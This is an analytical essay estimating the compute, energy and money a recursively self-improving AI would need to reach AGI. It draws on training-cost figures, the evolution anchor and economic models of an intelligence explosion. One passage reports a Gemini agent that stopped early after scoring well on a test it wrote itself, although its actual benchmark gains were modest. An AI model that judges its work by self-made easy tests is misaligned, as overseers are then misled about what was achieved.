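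The chip in this example is Nvidia's H100, which Epoch AI lists at a maximum of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second. If the chips deliver 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>, about 40% of the maximum, then one run takes

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 3600} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{8}\ \text{chip-hours}$$

At $2 an hour, 350 million chip-hours cost about $0.7 billion. Eighty runs, to match the number of agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiment, cost about $56 billion. (There is no evidence that eighty would be enough to reach AGI.)

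An H100 is rated at 700 watts. Epoch AI roughly doubles this to 1.4 kilowatts per chip to allow for the rest of the computing hardware. At that power, one run uses about 490 million kilowatt-hours, and eighty runs use 39 billion, or 39 terawatt-hours (TWh). The International Energy Agency put the electricity use of all the world's data centers in 2025 at 485 TWh, so the eighty runs would use about 8% of that amount.

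Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 246 million H100-hours and 310 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, and cost about $490 million. The cost per H100-hour is almost exactly the $2 assumed here. The power use is slightly lower than assumed, at about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, because chips in training draw about three-quarters of their peak power on average, which more than offsets the power used for cooling. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, eighty runs would use about 35 TWh.

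Utilization affects the cost more than any of these factors. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Under these assumptions, one run would cost between $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion, and eighty would cost between $48 billion and $225 billion. They assume even lower utilization for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on tasks and learns from its scores. This makes self-improvement more expensive, since reinforcement learning is one of the main ways a model can learn from its own attempts.

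The example also assumes that every run is the same size, which is probably optimistic. If each round used 5% more computing than the one before, the last run would be 47 times the size of the first, and all eighty together would cost about $670 billion at today's prices. Growth isn't inevitable, though. OpenAI used to increase training computing about a hundredfold with each generation of GPT, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expects growth to resume, though perhaps not for long.

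### The research around each run

Those costs cover only final training runs, which produce the models a company releases. Before a final run, a company tests ideas at smaller scale, generates synthetic data, and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with three companies' total spending on computing for research and development. The last column of the table applies the same proportions to the eighty-round example.

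| Company and period | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs | Eighty rounds at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | about $580 billion |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $460 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $250 billion |

The shares are uncertain. MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, whose training Denain and Wu could only estimate within a factor of ten. The last column is also uncertain, because a company's experiments inform several models, and a loop might reuse them over many rounds. But a loop would still need experiments to discover what to change. Without them, it would spend $0.7 billion each round to train much the same model again.

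Companies also need computing for inference, or running finished models for their users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between inference and research. A pure research loop would have no customers to serve, but it would still have to run its own AI researchers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which a company automates its research, allocates only 5% to 10% of the computing to running those researchers, compared with 20% for generating training data and 35% for experiments. These figures are guesses, but they resemble the spending breakdown that Denain and Wu found.

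### Chips and power in late 2026

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. Colossus 2 in Memphis had about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI bases its estimates partly on satellite images of cooling equipment and expects them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80% of the time.

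At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, New Carlisle could power about 740,000 H100s. One run from the example would occupy all of them for 20 days, and eighty runs in succession would take more than four years. Newer chips do more computation with the same power, so they would shorten these times. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the power record. In June 2026, Epoch projected that Colossus 2 would reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s over the summer, enough to finish a run in 13 days.

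These times apply only if the owner gives the whole site to one run, which is unlikely. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor share Colossus 2 with its owner. Cleanview's *The Third-Largest Data Center in America* ranks a 921-megawatt campus in Virginia ahead of Abilene, but Meta and Microsoft are both tenants there, so its size is a poor guide to the largest run it could host.

The world has enough chips for the eighty runs. Epoch AI puts global AI computing at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, which could finish the runs in 58 days, but almost all of those chips are already used for other work. OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025, about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, would need nearly two years. If half of it kept serving users and final runs got a tenth of the rest, the eighty runs would take more than 35 years. The actual wait would be much shorter because OpenAI's fleet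 is growing quickly, with its computing power roughly quadrupling in 2025, but a self-improvement loop would still have to compete for chips with everything else the company does.

Electricity is cheap compared with chips. At the $0.08 to $0.20 per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumed for Grok 4, 39 TWh costs between $3 billion and $8 billion, a small part of the $56 billion. The harder problem is getting that much power to one place. Ostrovsky describes grid connections as a bottleneck that has led AI companies to install their own gas turbines. xAI used them to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days, and the air near its Memphis site got measurably worse.

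The grid is short of capacity in some regions. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement in a July 2026 auction to secure power plants for 2028–29, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026). That shortfall is more than six times the capacity of New Carlisle.

Companies are planning much larger sites. SpaceX, which now owns the Colossus sites, has requested up to 6 gigawatts for a campus in Arizona, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). SpaceX cites $3.6 billion in grid upgrades, and the campus may need gas turbines until they are ready. The state's attorney general has asked the county to postpone its vote. If SpaceX builds the campus at full size, it could power more than 4 million H100s, enough to finish all eighty runs in about nine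 months.

Single training runs may need power on that scale within a few years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if trends continue, the leading machine in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, use $200 billion of hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs that year will need 4 to 16 gigawatts. The largest power plant in the United States generates about 7 gigawatts, so Ostrovsky expects companies to spread such runs over several sites connected by fiber-optic cable.

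### How much cheaper could training get?

Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year because researchers find better methods and data. Estimates of the rate differ greatly. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, nearly a threefold gain per year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, 2025) argued that the gain could be as high as 60-fold per year.

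Ho and colleagues' estimate is based on how well models predict text. Scher's is based on how little computing later models needed to match an earlier model's benchmark scores, so it also includes gains from post-training and from copying stronger models. Copying can greatly reduce the computing needed. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude to train its own models. A loop meant to surpass the best existing model has no stronger model to copy, so the lower estimate is probably the better guide to its costs.

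Suppose the eighty rounds are spread evenly over four years and each one trains a model only as good as the first. If training efficiency triples every year, the total falls from $56 billion to about $13 billion. If it improves sixtyfold every year, the total falls to about $4 billion. But the purpose of the loop is to build better models, and so far companies have spent the savings on larger ones. Ostrovsky notes that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year despite the gains in efficiency.

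### Training less often

A loop could also try each idea on a small model and save the full run for ideas that work. A trial at a thousandth of full scale would cost about $0.7 million, so a hundred trials would add 10% to the cost of a full run. If only one round in ten led to a full run, the full runs would cost $5.6 billion instead of $56 billion.

A loop that judged every idea on small models would risk undervaluing the changes that matter most at full scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the gain of about 22,000 times over eleven years that Ho and colleagues had measured. Small experiments and earlier published results together accounted for less than a factor of 100. Most of the rest came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run, above all the move to the transformer, the network design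 behind today's language models.

A small test can also mislead by being too easy. The Gemini agent in RSI Arena stopped after 12 hours, with 981 of its 1,000 GPU-hours unused, because its model had correctly answered 59 of 60 questions on a test the agent had put together itself. On the researchers' benchmarks, the model had closed a median of only 41% of the gap to Nvidia's assistant. In a loop where the final run costs $0.7 billion, the same mistake could instead lead to spending that money on a mediocre idea.

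Another way to save money is to continue training the existing model rather than start again. GPT-6 Astra's agent did this in its second round, which is partly why its last training job took less than an hour of one chip's time. However, Yang and colleagues warn that training on new data can overwrite what a model learned before, and that a model trained repeatedly on its own output risks model collapse. The agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 went back to the raw model for its second round. For a loop that starts from a leading model, continued training could save most of the $0.7 billion in many rounds, but the loop would probably still need to start again occasionally, and nobody knows how often.

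### Improvements that pay for themselves

Some self-improvement lowers the cost of later computing. The best-known case is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). It works much like the Darwin Gödel Machine but modifies programs other than its own, using Google's Gemini models to propose the changes.

Google used AlphaEvolve on the software that assigns jobs to machines in its data centers. The rule it found recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle. AlphaEvolve also sped up a piece of code used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1% and made its own successors slightly cheaper to train.

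In the eighty-round example, a 1% saving is worth about $7 million per run and $560 million in total. That total is thousands of times the $22,000 cost of the Darwin Gödel Machine's run, so a search of this kind can easily pay for itself. But 99% of the training cost would remain. Halving the cost of a run would take 69 further savings of the same size, each from a source the earlier ones hadn't already used.

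AlphaEvolve's improvements were also unusually easy to test. A computer can time a piece of code cheaply and precisely, while finding out whether a new model is more capable in general takes the expensive testing described above. The saving is valuable only because Google's bill is so large, whereas 1% of the cost of the whole RSI Arena study would have been $470.

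## How much computing did evolution use to produce human intelligence?

Biological evolution offers a way to estimate the computing needed for AGI without knowing how many rounds of self-improvement it would take. It is the only open-ended process known to have produced general intelligence, so the amount of computation it performed was enough at least once. The best-known estimate of that amount is 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, which is 200 trillion times the 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of a single run in the training example.

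### Counting the work of nervous systems

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated this in a 2020 draft report that forecast when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She reasoned that if human-designed algorithms are about as efficient as natural selection, training such an AI should take about as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons. This figure is known as the evolution anchor. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes the report as a likely major influence on AI safety researchers.

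Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation in full. Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra dates the first nervous systems to the time when animals split from other complex-celled life, about 600 million years ago. She rounds this to 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. (It is closer to 2 × 10<sup>16</sup>, but a factor of two makes little difference here.)

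She then estimates how much computation all nervous systems perform at any one moment. There are roughly 10<sup>21</sup> nematodes, which are tiny worms, and she assumes that each performs 10,000 FLOP per second. Together they perform 10<sup>25</sup>. Seven billion people at 10<sup>15</sup> each perform slightly less, and for most of evolutionary history there were no people at all. Cotra therefore treats the average ancestor as a nematode:

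$$10^{16}\ \text{s} \times 10^{21} \times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOP/s} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Cotra gave this anchor a weight of 10% in her forecast. Her other estimates were lower. The lowest was based on the computation that one human brain performs in a lifetime. Its median was 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, twice the size of the example run.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, made a similar earlier estimate by counting neurons. They also left out everything before nervous systems, because engineers can run computers on electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry of the cell. They started with 10<sup>19</sup> insects and gave each one 100,000 neurons, as many as a fruit fly has. This is deliberately high, since many small insects may have only a few thousand. Multiplying by ten to allow for other animals gives 10<sup>25</sup> neurons. The amount of computing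 needed then depends on how closely the simulation imitates each neuron, as the table shows for a billion years of evolution.

| How the simulation treats neurons | FLOP per second for each neuron | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Models whole groups of neurons together | 1 to 10 | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>42</sup> |
| Uses a very simple model of each neuron | 1,000 | 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> |
| Reproduces each neuron's electrical behavior | 1.2 million | 4 × 10<sup>47</sup> |
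| Also models the separate parts of each neuron | about 10<sup>9</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>50</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>51</sup> |

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that finishing the simulation in one year would require a computer that performs between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP per second, which amounts to 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> FLOP in total. Their factors support the upper speed but give 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP per second at the lower end, not 10<sup>31</sup>.

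Cotra's total falls just below the bottom of the table because she counts fewer neurons and assumes only about 33 FLOP per second for each. Neither choice is obviously wrong. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, note that estimates for a single human brain range from 10<sup>12</sup> to 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second, so estimates for even the best-studied nervous system differ by more than nine orders of magnitude.

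### The world around the neurons

Neurons respond to their surroundings, so Sempere objects that a rerun of evolution would have to simulate the environment too, just as a computer training AlphaGo has to keep track of the Go board. He doesn't know how detailed the environment would need to be, and the size of the correction depends almost entirely on that level of detail.

Sempere estimates that the video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per second. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running one Minecraft world for a billion years would take 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and that running the hardware used for an existing simulation of the Earth's atmosphere for that long would take 4 × 10<sup>29</sup>. Both are negligible next to 10<sup>41</sup>, although 10<sup>21</sup> worms would hardly fit into one Minecraft world.

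If the environment instead got as much computing as all the neurons, the total would only double. Spread over the Earth's surface, the environment's share would give every ten-by-ten-meter plot about four times as much computing as Minecraft needs. Giving every worm its own Minecraft world would raise the total to about 5 × 10<sup>48</sup> FLOP.

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues, more radically, that a true upper bound has to include every atom, not just the work of neurons, because what evolves is DNA and natural selection acts on whole organisms in their surroundings. The post assumes one operation per atom per second, 10<sup>28</sup> atoms in a person, 10<sup>10</sup> people, and a million times as many atoms again for other life and the environment. Over 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, that comes to 10<sup>60</sup> FLOP. (The post gives 10<sup>70</sup>, which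 Ahuja and Schmidt treat as a typing error.) Even 10<sup>60</sup> is probably too low, because one operation per atom per second can't capture how atoms affect one another.

Shulman and Bostrom think the best environment for evolving intelligence is unlikely to be a close copy of nature, because designers could reward abstract reasoning directly in a much simpler world. That seems right, but evolution is a useful benchmark because it worked, and nobody knows whether a simpler world would work. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to find the simplest adequate environment and gave up, partly because they would have been guessing what evolution might have managed with instead of estimating what it needed.

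### Checking the figure against energy

Computation takes energy, and scientists know fairly well how much energy the Earth receives. Ahuja and Schmidt describe an estimate by Ege Erdil, who starts from an energy budget of 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> joules a year. Landauer's principle gives the least energy a computer must use to erase one bit, about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at the Earth's surface temperature. Erdil then allows for 100 to 1,000 erasures per FLOP, for real systems that use 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum energy, and for the large share of the Earth's energy that evolution never used. He gets about 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP over a billion years.

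Ahuja and Schmidt replace the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of a human being. They argue that people turn energy into computation more efficiently than the Earth does on average, since most sunlight never reaches a nervous system. They get an upper bound of 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP using the brain's energy consumption, and 2 × 10<sup>40</sup>, a fifth of Cotra's figure, using the food energy of the whole body. Their upper bound from Landauer's principle is much higher, at 6 × 10<sup>46</sup>.

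The agreement with Cotra is less reassuring than it looks. A human body uses about 100 watts, and Cotra credits the brain with 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. At that efficiency, a billion years of the Earth's energy would power about 4 × 10<sup>46</sup> FLOP. The lower figure therefore depends mostly on further cuts totaling a factor of about two million, rather than on the body's efficiency. Ahuja and Schmidt also warn that converting energy into FLOP may be fundamentally flawed. Even a correct total for what animals computed would not include the extra computation needed to imitate them on a machine.

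That extra cost can be large. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, estimates that simulating a robot with a neural network as small as a nematode's takes about 9 joules an hour. A real organism of that size uses 0.004, about 2,000 times less. Winfield writes the energy needed to evolve a creature as

$$E = g \times p \times e$$

where *g* is the number of generations, *p* the size of the population, and *e* the energy needed to simulate and test one creature. He scales up from the nematode to the human brain, allows for longer tests, and puts *e* at about 0.1 exajoules (an exajoule is 10<sup>18</sup> joules). He then multiplies by a million to cover the population, the generations, other species that evolve alongside, and runs that fail. The result is 100,000 exajoules, nearly 200 years of humanity's energy use at the 2010 rate.

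Winfield calls the factor of a million very optimistic. A population of 1,000 evolving for 1,000 generations would account for the whole factor, leaving nothing for other species or failed runs. On the H100 chips from the training example, 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP would take about 350 billion exajoules, 3.5 million times Winfield's figure. That is about 6% of his upper bound for natural evolution, all the solar energy available to living things. His lower bound is just 8,000 exajoules, the food energy of seven ancestral species, so energy estimates alone can't determine how much computing evolution used.

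### What engineers could skip

All these totals include work that an engineer would avoid. Shulman and Bostrom point out that natural selection doesn't favor intelligence for its own sake. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before it benefits from what it learns. Much of natural selection acts on contests between immune systems and parasites. Lethal mutations keep recurring, and a species can get stuck with a design that an engineer could improve.

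Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding this waste could save "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" of computing, and that they have no good basis for choosing among these figures. Saving five would reduce Cotra's figure to 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP, still two billion times the example run, while saving 25 would reduce it to 10<sup>16</sup>, which one H100 could perform in 25 seconds. Nobody believes that AGI would take so little computing, but the range shows how little the original count constrains how much a better search would need. Cotra's model allows for at most five orders of magnitude of improvement over the methods of 2020.

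The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids one kind of waste in evolution, because it makes changes in response to logged failures, while natural mutations aren't directed at any problem. However, the language model that proposed the changes had learned from text written by people, so it started with knowledge that took all of evolutionary history to make possible. Its low cost therefore doesn't show how much less computing than evolution an artificial search would need if it started from nothing.

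### Was the Earth lucky?

The estimate of 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP assumes that running evolution once would be enough. If intelligence arises on only one in a million planets with life, evolution would have to be run about a million times to be likely to succeed, which would take 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP.

The existence of humans doesn't rule out the possibility that intelligence was very unlikely to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe where most planets with life produce human-level intelligence with a universe where only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> does. In both, everyone who asks how hard intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it evolved, so the fact that it evolved there tells them little about the odds. This is called an observation selection effect.

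*Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* examines how much this should raise the estimate. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil uses a model by the economist Robin Hanson whose median scenario has one expanding civilization arising for every 10<sup>20</sup> planets. The correction may be much smaller than a factor of 10<sup>20</sup>, because one long run is much more useful than many short ones. If intelligence requires *n* improbable steps in sequence, the chance of completing them all grows roughly with the *n*th power of the time available, as long as that chance is small. With six steps, a run about 2,000 times as long would raise the chance by a factor of 10<sup>20</sup>. Erdil concludes that the correction is probably at most six orders of magnitude. It could be zero if every ability that matters for general intelligence evolved in the last ten million years, after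 the last improbable step. These estimates depend on a model of alien civilizations, none of which has been observed.

Shulman and Bostrom ask instead how an observer should reason. They imagine that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you treat yourself as a random member of the group that exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so the probability of heads is

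$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.01} = \frac{100}{101}$$

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence that many people exist. Before you see your room number, this makes tails 100 times as likely as heads. Seeing the number exactly cancels this advantage, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favors a universe where intelligence evolves easily, because such a universe contains far more observers like us. Its supporters therefore need almost no biology to dismiss the worry about luck. But the assumption also implies that if you initially gave any chance at all to there being infinitely many observers like you, you should now be certain of it, which many people would consider an objection. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the selection effect remains a problem, so one has to look for evidence that it doesn't distort.

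One such source is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently. Observers must find intelligence in their own lineage, but not necessarily in others. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed memory and tool use, as did crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food, without training.

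This is good evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a clever animal without extraordinary luck. But Shulman points out in slides that the step from a crow or an octopus to a human may still be hard, and that their shared ancestor may, by luck, have had an unusually extensible nervous system. We also can't learn much from the absence of a second technological species on Earth, since the first to appear may prevent others from evolving.

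The timing of evolution provides more evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took most of the Earth's habitable period to appear, and argued that it probably takes far longer on a typical planet. A step is "hard" if it would normally take longer than the whole habitable period. If that period is 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion are left, humans appeared after 80% of it. Given that all *n* hard steps happen within the period, the chance that they finish this early is about 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance is 21% for seven steps, as Hanson calculated, and about two in ten billion for a hundred.

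The timing therefore rules out a long series of lucky accidents, and it makes more than one hard step since humans split from chimpanzees unlikely. But it doesn't limit how hard any single step was. Hanson compares the steps to locks that someone has to pick by trial and error within an hour. Among the people who succeed, a lock that normally takes a million years will take about as long as one that normally takes ten hours. A single step that hard could mean that rerunning evolution would take an infeasible amount of computing. *We Might Not Be So Strange* (Ball, 2025) reports newer research suggesting that the supposed hard steps may be less improbable than Carter thought.

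Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution but still leaves it some force. Most of the remaining doubt about the cost of AGI concerns the origin of neurons and the step from clever animals to people. Engineers may be able to skip the first because they already have artificial neurons, though Shulman and Bostrom caution that existing models of neurons could be missing something subtle.

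### Two hundred trillion times one run

At the training example's prices, 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP would cost about $1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup>, more than a billion times the world's annual economic output. All the AI chips in the world would need around 400 billion years to perform that many operations.

Nobody could begin such a run now, so the practical question is how long growth in computing would take to bring it within reach. If the largest affordable run grows by a factor of *r* each year, the wait is

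$$t = \frac{\ln(2 \times 10^{14})}{\ln r}\ \text{years}$$

Fivefold growth is the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate for recent years. The slowest rate in the table, a doubling every two years, is close to the rate Shulman and Bostrom used in 2012 for growth in the power of ordinary computers.

| Computing needed | Years at 5× a year | Years at 2.5× a year | Years if computing doubles every two years |
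|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP (Cotra's figure less five orders of magnitude) | 13 | 23 | 62 |
| 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 19 | 34 | 90 |
| 10<sup>41</sup> (Cotra) | 20 | 36 | 95 |
| 10<sup>47</sup> (Cotra's figure with Erdil's largest correction for luck) | 29 | 51 | 135 |
| 10<sup>60</sup> (every atom) | 48 | 84 | 221 |

If runs kept growing fivefold a year, even a simulation of every atom would be less than fifty years away, which is a reason to doubt that growth rate. Much of the recent growth came from spending more on each run, and spending can't keep rising much faster than the economy. Cotra assumed that the price of computing halves every two and a half years, so a dollar buys about 32% more each year. For runs to grow fivefold a year, spending on each run would have to rise by a factor of 3.8 a year. The cost of a run would go from $0.7 billion to $200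 billion in a little over four years, and to the annual output of the whole world economy in about nine. By then, runs would have grown by only six of the fourteen orders of magnitude. If runs grew by a factor of 2.5 a year instead, spending would reach the same two levels after about 9 and 19 years.

After that, progress would depend mainly on cheaper chips and better algorithms, which also have limits. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* lists the limits in Cotra's model. She capped spending at 1% of US economic output, which was about $200 billion, and allowed it to grow only with the economy after that. She capped the fall in the price of computing at a factor of a million and the algorithmic savings for the evolution anchor at a factor of 100,000. Starting from the example run, these three provide about 13.5 of the 14.3 orders of magnitude needed, and economic growth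 has to make up the rest. In her model, the chance that a run on the scale of evolution is both sufficient and affordable reaches 50% only around 2090 and then hardly rises. A comment on the post adds that memory has improved by about 18% per dollar each year since 2010, more slowly than she assumed for computing.

Energy is a harder limit to overcome than money. With H100s, 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP would use as much energy as the Earth's whole energy budget for almost 90,000 years. Chips will become more efficient, but even if they reached Landauer's minimum at ordinary temperatures, with the 100 to 1,000 erasures per FLOP that Erdil assumed, the run would take between 30,000 and 300,000 exajoules. That is roughly 60 to 600 years of humanity's energy use at the 2010 rate. Only a computer that avoided erasing information, which is possible in theory, could use less.

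### What the anchor can bound

If a simple environment is enough and evolution on Earth wasn't exceptionally lucky, 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP is a reasonable upper bound on the computing needed to evolve general intelligence. If either condition fails, evolving it might take more. The figure isn't a lower bound on the computing needed for AGI, because other methods may need far less.

Recent AI models suggest that developing AI takes far less computing than evolution used. Ahuja and Schmidt observe that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which on Cotra's figures is what all the nervous systems on Earth performed every two seconds. If evolution's efficiency were a good guide, GPT-4 should be about as capable as a slightly improved worm. One reply to *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* argues that this refutes the anchor, because a theory based on evolution's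 total would never have predicted the success of deep learning. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues more broadly that estimating the computing needed for AGI is the hard part of any such forecast, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Both criticisms count against using 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP as a best guess, but they matter less if it is used only as an upper limit.

The figure's relevance to a self-improving system depends on where the system starts. A loop that retrains a leading model begins with most of what people have written down, and does not need to repeat the history of the nervous system. Clune's AI-generating algorithm would start from something simple, which makes it much closer to evolution. If Cotra's count is right, Clune's algorithm, given the computing for all eighty training runs (4 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP), would have to search about 2.5 trillion times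 as efficiently as evolution did to produce general intelligence.

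## Would progress speed up, slow down or stall, and over how many years?

How long a self-improving system would take to reach AGI depends mostly on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. It could get easier because a better AI system can do more of the research, or harder because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. In economists' standard model for weighing these effects, a modest change in the assumptions lengthens the time from a few years to a thousand.

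### Ten doublings

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to describe technology in general. For AI, it is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=c\,S^{a}A^{-b}$$

Here *A* is AI capability, so the left side is its growth rate. *S* is research effort, and *c* is a constant that scales the growth rate. The exponent *a* gives the returns to effort. If *a* is 1, doubling research effort doubles the growth rate. A lower value means some of the extra work is wasted, for instance because teams duplicate each other's results. The exponent *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 1, each time capability doubles, the same effort produces half as much growth.

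While people do the research, *S* grows only as fast as companies add researchers and equipment. If they stop adding them, progress slows. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that steady progress has normally required ever more research, in fields from agriculture to semiconductors.

If AI does the research itself, *S* grows along with *A*. In the simplest case the two are equal, and the growth rate becomes *cA*<sup>*a*−*b*</sup>. Each doubling of capability then takes 2<sup>−(*a*−*b*)</sup> times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes one year. Ten doublings make the system about a thousand times as capable.

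| *a* − *b* | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 weeks | 4.7 years |
| 0.1 | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| 0 | 1 year | 10 years |
| −0.1 | 1.9 years | 14 years |
| −0.3 | 6.5 years | 30 years |
| −1 | 512 years | about 1,000 years |

In the top row, each doubling takes 19% less time than the last, so under the formula infinitely many doublings occur within 5.3 years. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for growth of this kind. No real system could become infinitely capable, so the formula must fail at some point, but it doesn't indicate where.

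Capability has no natural unit, so researchers often measure algorithmic efficiency instead, meaning how far better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of performance. That also gives them a way to estimate the ratio of *a* to *b*. Growth stays steady only when the rise in *S*<sup>*a*</sup> exactly cancels the fall in *A*<sup>−*b*</sup>, which happens when

$$\frac{a}{b}=\frac{\text{growth rate of }A}{\text{growth rate of }S}$$

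Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, which puts the ratio at 1, the boundary between speeding up and slowing down. Other estimates fall on both sides. One they cite has efficiency rising tenfold a year across the whole development process, which would make the ratio about 2.1. Another has efficiency rising only 1.5-fold a year for small models, which would make the ratio about 0.4.

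### The case for a runaway loop

Researchers at Forethought, an organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, have made the most detailed case for acceleration. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that if AI systems took over the work of improving AI software, they could quickly develop better systems, which would speed up the next round, even if the number of chips stayed the same. Building chip factories takes years, but a company can install a better algorithm on chips it already owns, so this loop could move very fast. Eth and Davidson think the evidence on past software research suggests that the loop could overcome diminishing returns.

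Davidson and Houlden simulate this argument. Their main inputs are the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, the returns to further research, the losses when many researchers work in parallel, and how far software can improve before reaching its limit. This last input can matter as much as the returns. If software reached its limit after three doublings, the acceleration in the table's top row would end in about two and a half years, with a system only eight times as capable as at the start.

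Under this argument, unlike Good's, a company could automate all its research and still see progress slow down if *b* is larger than *a*.

### Experiments need chips

AI research consists largely of experiments, which need computing. An automated laboratory could run a million copies of an AI researcher and still have to make them wait for chips. One simple way to include this is to split research effort into two parts:

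$$S=L^{k}E^{1-k}$$

Here *L* is research labor, human or artificial, *E* is the computing available for experiments, and *k* is the weight of labor. Suppose *a* is 1.3 and *b* is 1. If only labor matters, *k* is 1 and ten doublings take 4.7 years, as in the table's top row. Now suppose experiments matter too and the company buys no more chips. If labor and experiments have equal weight, *a* − *b* in the table becomes 1.3 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.35, and ten doublings take 38 years. If labor has a weight of one-third, they take about a century. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. In a company that minimizes its costs, an input's share of the costs should equal its weight, so the estimate suggests a weight of about one-third for labor.

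Even this formula may be too optimistic, because it assumes that enough extra labor can make up for any shortage of chips. If every idea needs a test of a certain size, additional researchers eventually contribute nothing. But the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year as companies buy more, so a shortage of experiments would make progress depend on how fast companies can expand their data centers, rather than stop it.

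Eth and Davidson think there are ways around this bottleneck. For example, better algorithms also reduce the computing that experiments need. If each doubling of efficiency halves the computing per experiment, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the bottleneck no longer weakens the loop.

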